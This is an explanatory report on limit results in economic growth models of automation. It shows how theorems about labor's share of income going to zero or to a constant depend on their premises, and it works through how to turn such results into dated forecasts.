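# Limit results in growth models of automation and how to forecast from them

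## What a limit result says and the model behind it

Growth models of automation describe mathematically an economy in which machines take over, task by task, work that people used to do. Economists use them to study how fast output grows and how the income from it is divided between workers and the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software). The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. In these models the two sum to one. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts the labor share of the US private business sector at about 58% in 2023.

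Many papers in this field prove a limit result, which is a theorem about what happens to a variable as time, capital or computing power grows without bound. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and finds that the labor share converges to zero as computing resources expand. Fortune (2026) reported this under the heading "Labor's share of GDP goes to zero", which many readers will take for a forecast.

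A limit result alone does not give a forecast for a particular year. Suppose the labor share is 60% in 2026 and shrinks by a twentieth of its value every year. By 2075 it is about 5%. If it instead stays at 60% until 2075 and then starts to shrink at the same rate, it still goes to zero. Both paths have the same limit, so knowing the limit doesn't help us choose between 60% and 5% as a forecast for 2075.

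A variable converges to a limit if, for any band around the limit, however narrow, the variable eventually enters the band and stays there. This definition puts no bound on how long that takes, so the first thousand years of the path could be changed in any way without changing the limit. The variable's course from today's value towards its limit is called the transition path, and a forecast for 2075 is a claim about that path. On the economics podcast Empiricrafting, one host gave more than 90% to the claim that after artificial general intelligence the labor share goes to zero "asymptotically", meaning in the limit. He could still bet on a labor share of 60% in 2075 without contradicting himself.

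Limit theorems differ in which variable grows without bound, and the difference matters for forecasting dates. In some theorems the variable is time. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for example, the capital share converges to one as the years pass, an outcome this report calls capital dominance. A model of this kind has equations for how things change from one year to the next, and putting numbers into those equations yields dates.

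In Restrepo's result, the quantity that grows is an input, computing power. Forecasting the labor share in 2075 therefore also requires knowing how much computing power there will be then and how far that amount lowers the share.

Other theorems give the change in total output when the productivity of some tasks goes to infinity, for example if software cost nothing to produce. This calculation compares today's economy with the same economy after the change, so it gives the size of the effect but not its timing. Jones and Tonetti do this for software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP, and find that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% under one common assumption. The model is needed to explain why the gain is so small and why the labor share may or may not go to zero.

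### The task model

Suppose producing output takes a fixed list of tasks. In farming, two of them are tilling the soil and planting the seed. Methods change (Jones and Tonetti trace tilling from hand labor to the ox and plow to the GPS-guided tractor), but the task stays on the list. Machines do a fraction α of the tasks and people do the remaining 1−α. Automation is a rise in α. The original papers often use β instead of α.

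A machine can entirely replace a worker within a single task, but it is harder to replace one task with another. No amount of tilling makes up for unplanted seed, for example. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another when their prices change. Coffee and tea are substitutes, with σ above one. If coffee doubles in price, many people switch to tea, and total spending on coffee may well fall. Tires and the rest of the car are complements, with σ below one. A car still needs four tires if their price doubles, so drivers end up spending more on them.

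With equally important tasks, economists write total output Y as a combination of the amounts Yᵢ of each task:

Y = [ ∫ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di ]^(σ/(σ−1))

We need the formula only to see how a task's share of spending depends on its price. Let p be the price of a task relative to the price of output, so that p = 1 for every task if all tasks cost the same. A cost-minimizing firm buys p^(−σ) units of the task for each unit of output. Multiplying by p gives the task's share of spending, p^(1−σ), as a multiple of the share it would have if all tasks cost the same. Doubling p raises the task's share by 41% at σ = 0.5, leaves it unchanged at σ = 1, and halves it at σ = 2.

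The labor share follows in two steps. Let W be the real wage, and let A be labor's productivity, the amount of a task that one worker completes in the time that W pays for. Under competition, a unit of a task that people do costs W/A. Each such task therefore takes (W/A)^(1−σ) of spending, and people do 1−α of the tasks, so the labor share X is

X = (1−α)(W/A)^(1−σ)

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) write the same share using labor per unit of output instead of the wage. Substituting the wage gives exactly the version here.

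The labor share is the fraction of tasks that people still do, times the spending on each of those tasks compared with an average task. Automation lowers the first factor. If the wage stayed constant, automating half of people's remaining tasks would halve the labor share. Wage growth acts on the second factor, and when σ is below one it raises the labor share, because buyers keep paying for the tasks that have become more expensive. This is the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending, while sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, shrink as a share of GDP. The formula also implies that when tasks are complements, workers who get better at their tasks lower the labor share, other things equal, because those tasks become cheaper.

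If σ is above one, the exponent is negative, so wage growth lowers the labor share. If σ is exactly one, the exponent is zero and the labor share is 1−α regardless of wages. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes the equivalent point that better technology cannot change how income is divided under the Cobb-Douglas production function, the standard textbook form with an elasticity of one.

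Complementarity also explains the small gain from free software. As the price of a task falls to zero, so does p^(1−σ), and practically all spending moves to the other tasks, which are no more plentiful than before. A task that holds back total output because it does not expand with the rest is a bottleneck, or what Jones and Tonetti call a "weak link". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares the economy to a car in which some parts could handle 300 miles an hour but the slower parts limit the speed. If the tasks that become infinitely productive account for a fraction s of spending today, Jones and Tonetti show that output rises by the factor (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). With s at 2% and σ at 0.5, that is the 2% gain for software. With s at one third, their stand-in for all cognitive work, and σ at their preferred 0.3, output rises by less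 than a fifth. The gain becomes infinite as σ approaches one, so the result depends heavily on a parameter that nobody observes directly.

### Automation against wages

Automation changes the wage W, so raising α in the labor share formula while holding W fixed does not give a valid prediction. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) illustrates this with an economy that has one unit of capital, one unit of labor and σ = 0.5. Solving the task model at those settings, with labor's productivity A equal to one, gives the following figures.

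| Fraction of tasks that machines do (α) | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.38 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 1.72 | 1.46 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 1.92 | 1.33 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

As the first fifth of the tasks is automated, the wage rises by 38% and labor's share falls by only six points. Over the next three tenths, labor's share falls by another 44 points and the wage returns to its starting level. Once half the tasks are automated, a machine costs a firm as much as a worker, so further automation brings no gain. Korinek and Suh conclude that labor's fate can change rapidly once automation passes certain thresholds. A forecaster who saw only the first three rows of the table and drew a line through them would miss most of what follows.

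The stock of capital does not grow in that example. If it does grow, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds. The automation rate, θ, is the fraction of the tasks people still do that passes to machines each year. If θ is constant, people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Aghion and colleagues simulated such an economy, beginning with no automation. The capital share of income rose from zero and levelled off at around one third, so workers kept about two thirds of income even as their share of the tasks approached zero. Abundant, cheap capital lowered the price of automated goods, people's tasks became relatively expensive, and this Baumol effect made up for the tasks they lost. The simulated economy settles onto a balanced growth path, on which output grows at a constant rate and income shares stay constant.

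That result holds only if θ is modest. Aghion and colleagues, crediting Restrepo, note that the capital share can go to one in the same model if θ is high enough relative to the rate of investment. They describe the general case as a race between automation, which raises the capital share, and the falling price of automated goods, which lowers it. Which effect is larger depends on details of how automation happens, and they concede that economists do not know enough to specify those details.

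### The record any theorem has to fit

Average income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year since 1870. The Great Depression and the Second World War caused large departures from this trend, but it then resumed. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) stresses that electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during this period. Many of them automated work on a large scale, yet none visibly changed the long-run growth rate. One can read this as evidence that new technologies do not speed up growth. Jones also raises the possibility that growth would have slowed without them, in which case a steady supply of great inventions was needed to keep it at 2%.

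Income shares moved slowly too. In Jones and Tonetti's data for private business, the capital share was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. Over the same years, they estimate that the fraction of tasks done by machines rose from 33% to 81%. This estimate should be treated with caution because they had a language model list the tasks and judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. They call the measurement "heroic". If it is roughly right, the formula implies that the labor share would have fallen from 65% in 1950 to about 18% in 2023 had the wage not risen relative to labor's productivity at its own tasks. The actual share in 2023 was 58%. At σ = 0.3, that difference implies that W/A rose roughly fivefold, or 2.2% a year, which is not far from the growth of average income. On these numbers, the Baumol effect offset most of automation's effect on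 the labor share over seven decades.

The history counts against some versions of the model. With σ equal to one, the steady rise in α should have pushed up both the capital share and the growth rate, but neither rose steadily for most of the twentieth century. Computers provide more direct evidence. A desktop machine now holds about 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If σ is below one, this share should fall as computing gets much cheaper.

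A rival explanation for the stable shares drops the fixed list of tasks. In work by Acemoglu and Restrepo that Aghion and colleagues discuss, people invent new tasks for themselves about as quickly as machines take over old ones, so α need not rise. Jones and Tonetti prefer to treat most of these new tasks as new ways of doing old ones. The choice matters little for describing the past, since either account can reproduce roughly constant shares, but a forecaster who adopts the rival explanation has to say why people will keep inventing tasks as quickly as machines take them over.

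We also can't infer the limit from the historical record. Jones and Tonetti fit one model to US history and run it forward under three assumptions about the very last tasks on the list. The capital share ends at zero in one run, near 36% in another and at 100% in the third, but the three paths of income per person are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

A forecast for a given year therefore needs several things that a limit lacks:

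- A starting point: today's labor share and today's α, for a stated country and sector.
- A speed, which depends on how fast tasks pass to machines and how fast wages rise meanwhile.
- A date from which the theorem's assumptions hold. Restrepo's result applies once computers can do all valuable work, and the convergence to zero is equally true whether that happens in 2030 or in 2130.
- A spread, meaning a range of values for the chosen year with a probability attached, because the starting point, the speed and the date are all uncertain.

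## What each theorem assumes and concludes

Economists have proved that automation drives labor's share of income to zero, and they have also proved that the share settles at a constant. Both kinds of proof are sound. They start from different premises, so anyone who wants to forecast from a limit result has to find the premise that produces its conclusion, and the abstract often leaves it out. Five questions usually turn it up:

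1. Do machines take over all tasks by some finite date, only in the limit, or never? "Only in the limit" means that people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but is still positive in every year.
2. What grows without bound? It may be the stock of capital, for example, or computing power.
3. What is σ, and between which things? Tasks can be hard to swap for one another while a machine replaces a worker perfectly within each task.
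4. What does the model hold fixed? Land, energy, tastes, working hours and the list of tasks are the usual candidates.
5. Which premise does the work? To find out, change the premises one at a time. The conclusion will survive most of the changes and reverse under one or two.

### Automation that never finishes

Aghion and colleagues assume a constant automation rate θ, complementary tasks, a fixed number of workers, and investment of a constant fraction s of output in new capital. In their simulation, the labor share settled at about two thirds. It settled because automation has the same effect on output as an improvement in workers' productivity.

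Suppose people do 10% of the tasks and machines then take over half of those. The same workforce now does 5% of the tasks, so each gets twice as much labor. When tasks are complements, the scarce ones limit output, so the extra labor on them raises output a great deal. Cutting people's share of the tasks by 1% has the same effect as raising every worker's productivity by 1/(1−σ) percent, or 2% at σ = 0.5. If people's share falls at rate θ a year, "effective labor", the workforce times this productivity, grows at θ/(1−σ) a year. Firms also have to spread their capital over more tasks, which makes it less useful, but this effect dies out as machines' share of the tasks approaches 100%.

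An economy with a constant investment rate and steadily growing effective labor is the standard textbook growth model, which settles onto a balanced growth path with output growing at θ/(1−σ), provided that capital can keep up. Let A_K be the output that one unit of capital would produce in a year if machines did everything, and let δ be the fraction of capital that wears out each year. An economy of machines alone would grow at sA_K − δ, and labor keeps a positive share if

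θ/(1−σ) < sA_K − δ

With s = 30%, A_K = 0.5, δ = 5% and σ = 0.5, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, capital alone could grow by 10% a year. The labor share then stays positive if θ is below 5%, settling at 53% when θ is 1% and at 33% when θ is 2.5%. It falls to zero if θ is 5% or more. The Baumol effect keeps the labor share above zero only when capital can grow faster than effective labor. Otherwise capital stays scarce and its share of income approaches 100%.

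Aghion and colleagues also need all other technological progress to stop. If technology also kept raising the productivity of capital and labor at a constant rate, their equations imply that capital would become ever more plentiful relative to effective labor, and the labor share would rise towards 100%. The model can therefore produce a labor share of 0%, 100% or some constant in between, depending on the rates assumed.

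### A speed limit for a stable share

Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, keep these tasks and the constant θ but let people decide how much to save and how many hours to work. They divide the population into workers and capitalists, who differ only in that capitalists are better at investing. A capitalist's capital loses a fraction δ of its value each year to wear and holding costs, and a worker's capital loses more. Everyone is impatient and discounts the future at a rate of ρ a year. A stable labor share is then a possible outcome if

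θ < (1−σ)(A_K − δ − ρ)

The term A_K − δ − ρ measures the gain from saving in an economy that produces with machines alone. Capital would earn A_K and lose δ to depreciation, and ρ is the minimum return people require to put off consumption.

The proof starts from the labor share formula, X = (1−α)(W/A)^(1−σ). People's share of the tasks, 1−α, falls at the rate θ. With A constant, X can therefore stay constant only if the wage grows at θ/(1−σ) a year forever. Workers' consumption then grows as well, and capitalists' consumption has to grow at the same pace. Capitalists will choose such a path only if saving pays well enough, and the return that makes them do so is δ + ρ + θ/(1−σ). Faster automation thus requires a higher return on capital. In the limit that return cannot exceed A_K, because capital cannot earn more than it would produce if machines did everything. As long as the required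 return is below A_K, something is left for workers, and their share settles at

X = 1 − ((δ + ρ + θ/(1−σ)) / A_K)^(1−σ)

Once the required return reaches A_K, nothing is left and capital dominance follows.

With A_K = 0.25, δ = 6%, ρ = 4% and σ = 0.5 (again only for illustration), the threshold for θ is 7.5% a year. The labor share settles at 31% if θ is 1%, at 20% if θ is 3% and at 6% if θ is 6%. All three count as "stable" in the theorem, which only means that the share does not go to zero, so a stable share can be far below today's 58%. Bond and Kremens's own rough calibration puts current US automation below the threshold.

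In this model people take part of their growing wealth as leisure, and hours worked shrink towards zero whether or not the labor share does. The fall in hours helps keep the labor share above zero, because scarcer labor commands a higher wage. When Bond and Kremens instead fix hours, the threshold falls to η(1−σ)(A_K − δ − ρ), where η, which they take to be below one, measures how easily people trade consumption for leisure. At η = 0.3 the threshold in our example drops from 7.5% to 2.25%. If machines take over 3% of the remaining tasks each year, labor ends up with 20% of income when people can cut their hours and with nothing when they can't.

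When σ and η add up to less than one, so that tasks are strong complements and so are consumption and leisure, the theorem allows both capital dominance and a positive labor share for some automation rates. If workers consume little, leisure is worth little to them, so they work long hours. The additional labor pushes wages down so far that total labor income falls, which keeps their consumption low. The economy can therefore get stuck in capital dominance, although with the same technology and tastes it could also have settled at a positive labor share. In the November 2024 draft, the width of this range of automation rates is (1−σ−η) times the gap between what workers and capitalists lose on their capital each year. If that gap is five percentage points in our example, both outcomes are possible for θ between 6.5% and 7.5%. Within the range, even someone who knew every parameter exactly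 could not predict which limit the economy will reach. The range disappears if workers can invest as well as capitalists do.

We can also infer little from capital dominance about whether workers are poor. In every case that Bond and Kremens study, workers' consumption grows without bound. Up to the threshold, faster automation makes their consumption grow faster, at the same rate as the whole economy. Beyond the threshold, their consumption falls behind that of capitalists.

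### Computers that can do everything

Restrepo replaces the premise that the list of human tasks shrinks with two stronger ones. The first is that by some finite date, computers can do every kind of valuable work, each with a finite amount of computing power, or "compute". The second is that total compute grows without bound. These premises cover physical work, with compute standing for a bundle of computing power and energy that can run machines. They also cover the work of therapists and doctors, assuming that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. Because compute is scarce, firms use it only where it pays, so Restrepo does not assume that computers actually do all this work.

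Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if its amount or price must grow without bound as output does, and supplementary if output can grow without bound while both stay limited. He suggests energy, food, logistics and science as bottlenecks, and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as supplementary work. In the task model with a constant σ, every task is a bottleneck by this definition, even when σ is above one, because a task in fixed supply keeps getting more valuable as output rises. Work can be supplementary only if demand for it levels off.

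The proof that computers end up doing bottleneck work is by contradiction. Output must grow without bound, since society could divide its growing compute evenly over all kinds of work. Suppose that only people ever did some kind of bottleneck work. The number of people is limited, so the amount of this work would stay limited and its price would rise without bound. The value of an additional unit of compute elsewhere does not rise, so moving some compute to the bottleneck would eventually create more value than leaving it where it is. People therefore cannot remain the only ones doing this work.

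Restrepo argues that the gains from specialization do not guarantee that people keep the work at which they are relatively best. Complete specialization would leave a fixed amount of one kind of work beside an ever-growing amount of another, which is a poor way to produce anything that needs both. Likewise, when one of two trading partners is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

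Once computers share in all bottleneck work, a worker is worth the compute that she frees for other uses. In the simplest case all work is a bottleneck and all workers are alike. Let e be the number of units of compute that it takes to replace one worker, H the number of workers, Q the total amount of compute, and v the output from one unit of compute. Output is then

Y = v(Q + eH)

Economists call this linear because each additional unit of compute adds the same amount, v, to output, however much compute there already is. Workers and compute no longer make each other more productive, so their contributions add up. Supplementary work adds another limited amount.

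The wage is ve, because no employer pays a worker more than it costs to replace her with compute. People in supplementary work earn less than this cap. If they earned more, firms would automate their work as well. The labor share is therefore at most

eH / (Q + eH)

If the economy has just enough compute to replace its whole workforce, the bound is 50%. With 99 times that much compute, the bound is 1%, and it goes to zero as Q grows.

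This result differs from that of Aghion and colleagues because of the cap on wages. When tasks are complements, the labor share can stay stable only if wages rise forever to make up for the tasks that people lose. Wages can rise forever in Aghion and colleagues' model because in every year there are tasks that no machine can do at any price. In Restrepo's model, a machine can do every task at some price, and wages stop rising when they reach that price.

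Restrepo's theorem allows very different paths. If compute is the scarce input, firms automate each worker's tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute, and total wages rise throughout. If software is the scarce input, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Wages for a skill can then jump up or down, and they always drop when computers become able to do its last remaining task, because workers lose the premium they earned for being irreplaceable.

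He also extends the model to research, assuming that computers can do all scientific work and that compute grows at a constant rate g. Output growth then converges to g(1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows at 20% a year and β = 2, output would eventually grow at 30% a year. This is very fast but not explosive, because the growth rate settles at a constant.

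### New tasks for people

Restrepo also co-wrote the paper with the best-known theorem on the other side, in which new tasks for people offset automation. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), researchers can either automate an existing task or invent a new one, and people have an advantage over machines in new tasks. Each new task replaces the oldest one. For example, machines might do 60 of 100 tasks at the start of a year. During the year they take over two more, but researchers also invent two new tasks for people, which replace two old machine tasks, so machines still do 60 at the end.

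The theorem mainly shows why the economy returns to this balance. If automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, workers who lose their tasks crowd into the remaining ones, and labor becomes cheap relative to capital. Replacing workers then saves firms less, and inventing tasks that use labor earns more, so research shifts towards new tasks until the balance returns. Income shares are stable in the long run, although inequality between workers of different skill can widen during the adjustment.

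The argument fails if capital is cheap enough relative to labor in the long run. Automation is then profitable no matter how far wages fall, and machines take over all tasks. The argument also assumes that people are better than machines at newly invented tasks. If an AI system could learn each new task as soon as it appeared, new tasks would not benefit labor.

### Opposite limits from the same data

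Answering the five questions for each theorem shows where they part.

| | Aghion and colleagues | Bond and Kremens | Restrepo | Acemoglu and Restrepo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do machines take over all tasks? | Only in the limit | Only in the limit | They can by a finite date | No, new tasks keep arriving |
| What grows without bound? | Capital | Capital | Compute | Capital and the number of inventions |
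| σ | Below one | Below one | Any value between tasks, perfect replacement within each | Not the source of the result |
| Held fixed | Investment rate, workforce, list of tasks | θ, tastes, list of tasks | Workforce, list of tasks | People's advantage in new tasks |
| Premise that does the work | Some tasks are beyond machines in every year | θ stays below the threshold | Every task has a finite compute cost | People are better at new tasks |
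| Labor share in the limit | Constant if θ is modest | Constant or zero | Zero | Constant unless capital is very cheap |

This century's data might not be enough to test the premise about the last tasks. If 81% of tasks were automated by 2023, as Jones and Tonetti estimate, and machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, people will still do about 4% of tasks in 2100. If automation then continues at the same pace and capital accumulates quickly enough, the labor share settles at a constant. If machines instead take over the last 4% in 2101, the labor share heads to zero. The statistics through 2100 would be the same in both cases.

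The other premises are no easier to check. Whether hospitality is a bottleneck depends on what people would pay for it if output were a thousand times larger and there were no more waiters than today. Whether people will be better at new tasks depends on tasks that nobody has thought of. Even θ, which one can at least try to measure, is hard to check, because the threshold in Bond and Kremens applies to a rate that holds forever, and an estimate for the 2020s cannot show that the rate will last.

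If a theorem's premises hold, so does its conclusion. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how likely the premises are to hold, especially the one the conclusion depends on most.

### Objections to Restrepo's premises

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, examine Restrepo's premises, starting with the claim that computers can do all valuable work. It is hard to see how compute could replace an athlete, since people watch sport for the human struggle and achievement. They suggest weakening the definition so that computers need only do enough tasks for output to grow without bound.

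The weaker definition is enough for the result on growth, but not always for the result on the labor share. Suppose that computers can do every task but one, and that σ is exactly one. Output still grows without bound as compute expands, but the human task keeps a constant share of spending, say 10%, forever. For the labor share to vanish, demand for the human task has to level off, as in Thompson and colleagues' example, or other things have to substitute for it easily.

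They also question the assumption of constant returns, which means that doubling all work doubles output. Rare earth minerals and other scarce materials could break it, because more work does not create more of them. Restrepo partly addresses this by counting energy as part of compute where necessary, and he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. If it doesn't, and landowners always receive 10% of income, the labor share still goes to zero, because the same workers compete with ever more compute for the other 90%. But the wage no longer settles at a constant. Each additional unit of compute has less land to work with and adds less output, which lowers the cost of replacing a worker. Once compute dwarfs human work, a further thousandfold increase in compute would halve wages. Restrepo notes that wages and land rents together would still rise, which would benefit workers who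 own land.

If scarce materials stopped compute from growing, the limit would change. For example, if compute stopped at nine times the amount needed to replace the workforce, the bound on the labor share would stay at 10%.

Restrepo's production function turns work directly into what consumers value, so constant returns must also hold for tastes. Thompson and colleagues object that people spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment as they grow richer. This shift does not help workers if computers can also provide those things, but it could if people increasingly wanted what only other people can supply.

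*Growth Automation and the Log Run Share* (2021) proves that the labor share tends to zero even if there are sectors without robots at every date and workers can keep moving into them. The result depends on tastes being "asymptotically homothetic", meaning that very rich people stop changing how they divide their spending as they get richer. If tastes kept shifting towards human work, the proof would fail. Nobody has data on tastes at a hundred times today's income, so we can't yet rule this out.

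Thompson and colleagues add that people may want to keep working for creative expression or learning. That might well preserve jobs, but it is less clear that it would preserve the labor share, since people who work for pleasure may accept low pay.

The critics also doubt that workers will gain from the transition. Restrepo proves that total wages with AI are at least as high as in an economy without any compute. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce there as before. If they could earn more in the zone than outside it, the economy would not be using its labor efficiently, which competition rules out. But the comparison is with an economy that has no automation of this kind, and today's economy already has some. The proof allows total wages to fall between now and the limit, as does Restrepo's own analysis of sudden software breakthroughs. The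 critics seem to me right that the theorem leaves this possibility open.

Their longest objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The graphics chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can substitute for better chips. From 2014 to 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. But algorithms have theoretical limits too, and without progress in chips or algorithms, more computing power costs proportionally more. Cost already holds back automation that is technically possible. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for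 decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks fell by half every year.

One of Thompson and colleagues' examples is ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether AI systems can work out and apply rules they have not seen before. In August 2025 the best system scored 16%, against 62% for the average person. They argued that matching people on tasks like these could take many orders of magnitude more compute and greatly postpone AGI. In 2026 scores passed 90%. Some tasks surely do need far more compute than others, but the low score in 2025 was a poor guide to how long the gap would last.

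Slow growth in compute delays the fall in the labor share, possibly by many decades, but does not change Restrepo's limit. The limit fails only if compute stops growing, which Thompson and colleagues think could happen if automation stays too expensive to justify the investment. A simple version of the missing analysis closely resembles the condition for Aghion and colleagues' model. If owners reinvest a constant fraction of what their compute produces, compute keeps growing as long as the reinvested output from each unit buys more new compute in a year than the amount of that unit that wears out. Whether it does depends on the cost of chips and electricity.

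## Finding how fast the limit is approached

A labor share that converges to zero approaches it without ever reaching it, but a forecaster can ask when the share will fall below a stated level, such as 10%. The answer depends on where the share starts and how fast it falls. If it shrinks at a steady rate r per year, going from X₀ to X₁ takes ln(X₀/X₁)/r years. A fall from 60% to 10% takes 179 years at 1% a year and 36 years at 5%.

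In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcast episode on Restrepo's theorem, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin replaced the infinite horizon with the hundred years after artificial general intelligence (AGI). Benzell gave more than 90% to a very large fall in labor's share within that century, from about 60% to roughly 5%, 10% or 20%. He gave less than 10% to a share below 1%. Because the horizon is fixed, these odds are about the speed of the decline. Falling to 20% in a century takes a decline of 1.1% a year, falling to 5% takes 2.5%, and falling to 1% takes 4.1%. Fradkin doubted that we can learn much about a hundred years from a result about infinity.

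The phrase "long run" doesn't specify a time horizon either. A contributor to the World Bank's Development Impact blog collected the articles with "long run" in their titles from three development economics journals. In the 23 articles that used data, the median long run was 32 years. In the macroeconomic articles, the long run ranged from 9 to 10,000 years.

Depending on the theorem, a forecaster can derive a yearly rate, a date, or a limit on the size of the effect. The worked examples below are this report's own calculations from published formulas, not published results, and they use continuously compounded growth rates.

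### A rate from the labor share formula

Recall the formula X = (1−α)(W/A)^(1−σ). Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives the growth rate of each part. People's share of the tasks, 1−α, shrinks at the automation rate θ. Writing g_X, g_W and g_A for the growth rates of the labor share, the wage and labor's productivity at its tasks, we get

g_X = (1−σ)(g_W − g_A) − θ

The labor share falls if people lose tasks faster than rising wages make their remaining tasks more expensive.

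Jones and Tonetti put θ at 1.7% a year for US private business since 1950 and set σ to 0.3. Suppose that wages grow by 2% a year and that people get no better at any given task, so g_A is zero. The labor share then changes by 0.7 × 2% − 1.7% = −0.3% a year. It goes to zero in the limit, but starting from 60%, it is still about 52% after 50 years and 48% in 2100, and it takes 231 years to halve.

The 0.3% is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a modest error in either one changes the forecast a lot. If θ is a tenth higher than 1.7%, labor's share after 50 years is 47% instead of 52%, and if θ is a tenth lower, it is 56%. Jones and Tonetti redo their historical accounts with an automation rate half as high as the one they measured. At that rate the difference changes sign, and labor's share rises to 79% in 50 years. Their simulations assume that people get 0.5% better at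 their tasks each year, and adding that to the first example lowers the 52% to 43%.

Either force would work quickly without the other. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, capital's share of income would have been practically zero by 2023. The actual share was 42%. Without further automation to offset the improvement in machines, about seventy years would have been enough for the share to get very close to its limit.

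If we now double θ to 3.4% and leave wage growth at 2%, the labor share falls by 2% a year and is down to about 22% after 50 years. But holding wage growth fixed is a mistake, because faster automation also raises wages. Although g_W and θ are separate terms in the formula, we can't choose them independently.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labor share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Further automation lowers labor's share of output, which raises wages if the share is above that level and lowers them if it is below. In the small economy of Korinek and Suh, with capital fixed, the wage also rose to a peak, when labor's share was about 84%, and then fell.

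You can catch the mistake by working out what a chosen wage path implies for output. The labor share is wages divided by output per worker, so output per worker must grow at g_W − g_X. The table gives the results for θ = 3.4%, σ = 0.3, g_A = 0 and a starting labor share of 60%.

| Wage growth per year | Change in labor share per year | Labor share after 50 years | Implied growth of output per worker |
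|---|---|---|---|
| −3.7% | −6.0% | 3% | 2.3% |
| 2.0% | −2.0% | 22% | 4.0% |
| 3.0% | −1.3% | 31% | 4.3% |
| 4.0% | −0.6% | 44% | 4.6% |
| 4.9% | 0% | 60% | 4.9% |

In the original example with θ = 1.7%, output per worker grew by 2.3% a year. Doubling θ while keeping wage growth at 2% implicitly assumes that output growth rises to 4%. Keeping output growth at 2.3% instead gives the first row, in which wages collapse and labor's share ends up at 3%. Neither choice is more neutral than the other. If capital can keep up with automation, as in the stable case of Aghion and colleagues, wage growth eventually rises to θ/(1−σ), which is the 4.9% in the last row.

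The last column also shows why a forecast of output growth is a poor way to pin down the labor share. Substituting g_W = g_Y + g_X into the formula, where g_Y is the growth of output per worker, gives

g_X = [(1−σ)(g_Y − g_A) − θ] / σ

At σ = 0.3, an error of one percentage point in wage growth shifts g_X by 0.7 points, but the same error in output growth shifts it by 2.3 points. With the same θ and σ, forecasts of growth in output per worker as close as 4.0% and 4.6% imply labor shares of 22% and 44%.

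We can invert this formula to find the automation rate that a published scenario implies. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) gives both growth and labor's share after ten years for two scenarios. In the pessimistic one, based on Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will displace relatively few tasks, growth is 2.1% and labor's share ends at 56.6%. In the optimistic one, growth is 4.1% and the share ends at 51.4%. If both start from 60% and the workforce stays the same size, labor's share falls by 0.6% a year in the first and 1.5% in the second. At σ = 0.3 and with g_A = 0, the implied automation rates are 1.6% and 3.3%. The pessimistic scenario in effect assumes that automation continues at its historical pace, while the optimistic one assumes that this pace doubles. Although labor's share falls much faster in the optimistic scenario, labor's total income rises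 more, by 29% over the decade compared with 16%.

### The approach to a constant share

Extending a steady rate of decline for 50 years makes sense only if the share is approaching zero. If it is approaching a positive constant, only the gap between the share and that constant shrinks toward zero, so the decline slows as the gap closes.

In the economy of Aghion and colleagues, with the same illustrative numbers as before, including σ = 0.5, two gaps have to close before the labor share settles. The first is between capital and effective labor, which grows at θ/(1−σ). When capital is scarce, each unit of it produces more output and so funds more investment, which closes the gap. Near the balanced growth path, this gap shrinks at a yearly rate equal to the final labor share times (θ/(1−σ) + δ), where δ is the 5% of capital that wears out each year. The second gap is between machines' share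 of the tasks and 100%, and it shrinks at the rate θ.

| Automation rate θ | Labor share in the limit | Years to halve the capital gap | Years to halve the task gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 19 | 69 |
| 2.5% | 33% | 21 | 28 |
| 4.5% | 7% | 74 | 15 |

The economy approaches its limit at the pace of the slower of two processes, the adjustment of capital and the automation of tasks. With θ at 1%, capital adjusts within a few decades, but the set of tasks still done by people takes 69 years to halve, so the economy spends well over a century close to its limit before reaching it more fully. With θ at 4.5%, tasks pass to machines quickly and capital is the slower process. That rate is just below the 5% threshold at which the theorem's limit for labor's share changes from a constant to zero. Adjustment takes longer the closer θ is to this threshold, so several decades of data would do little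 to show which side of it an economy is on.

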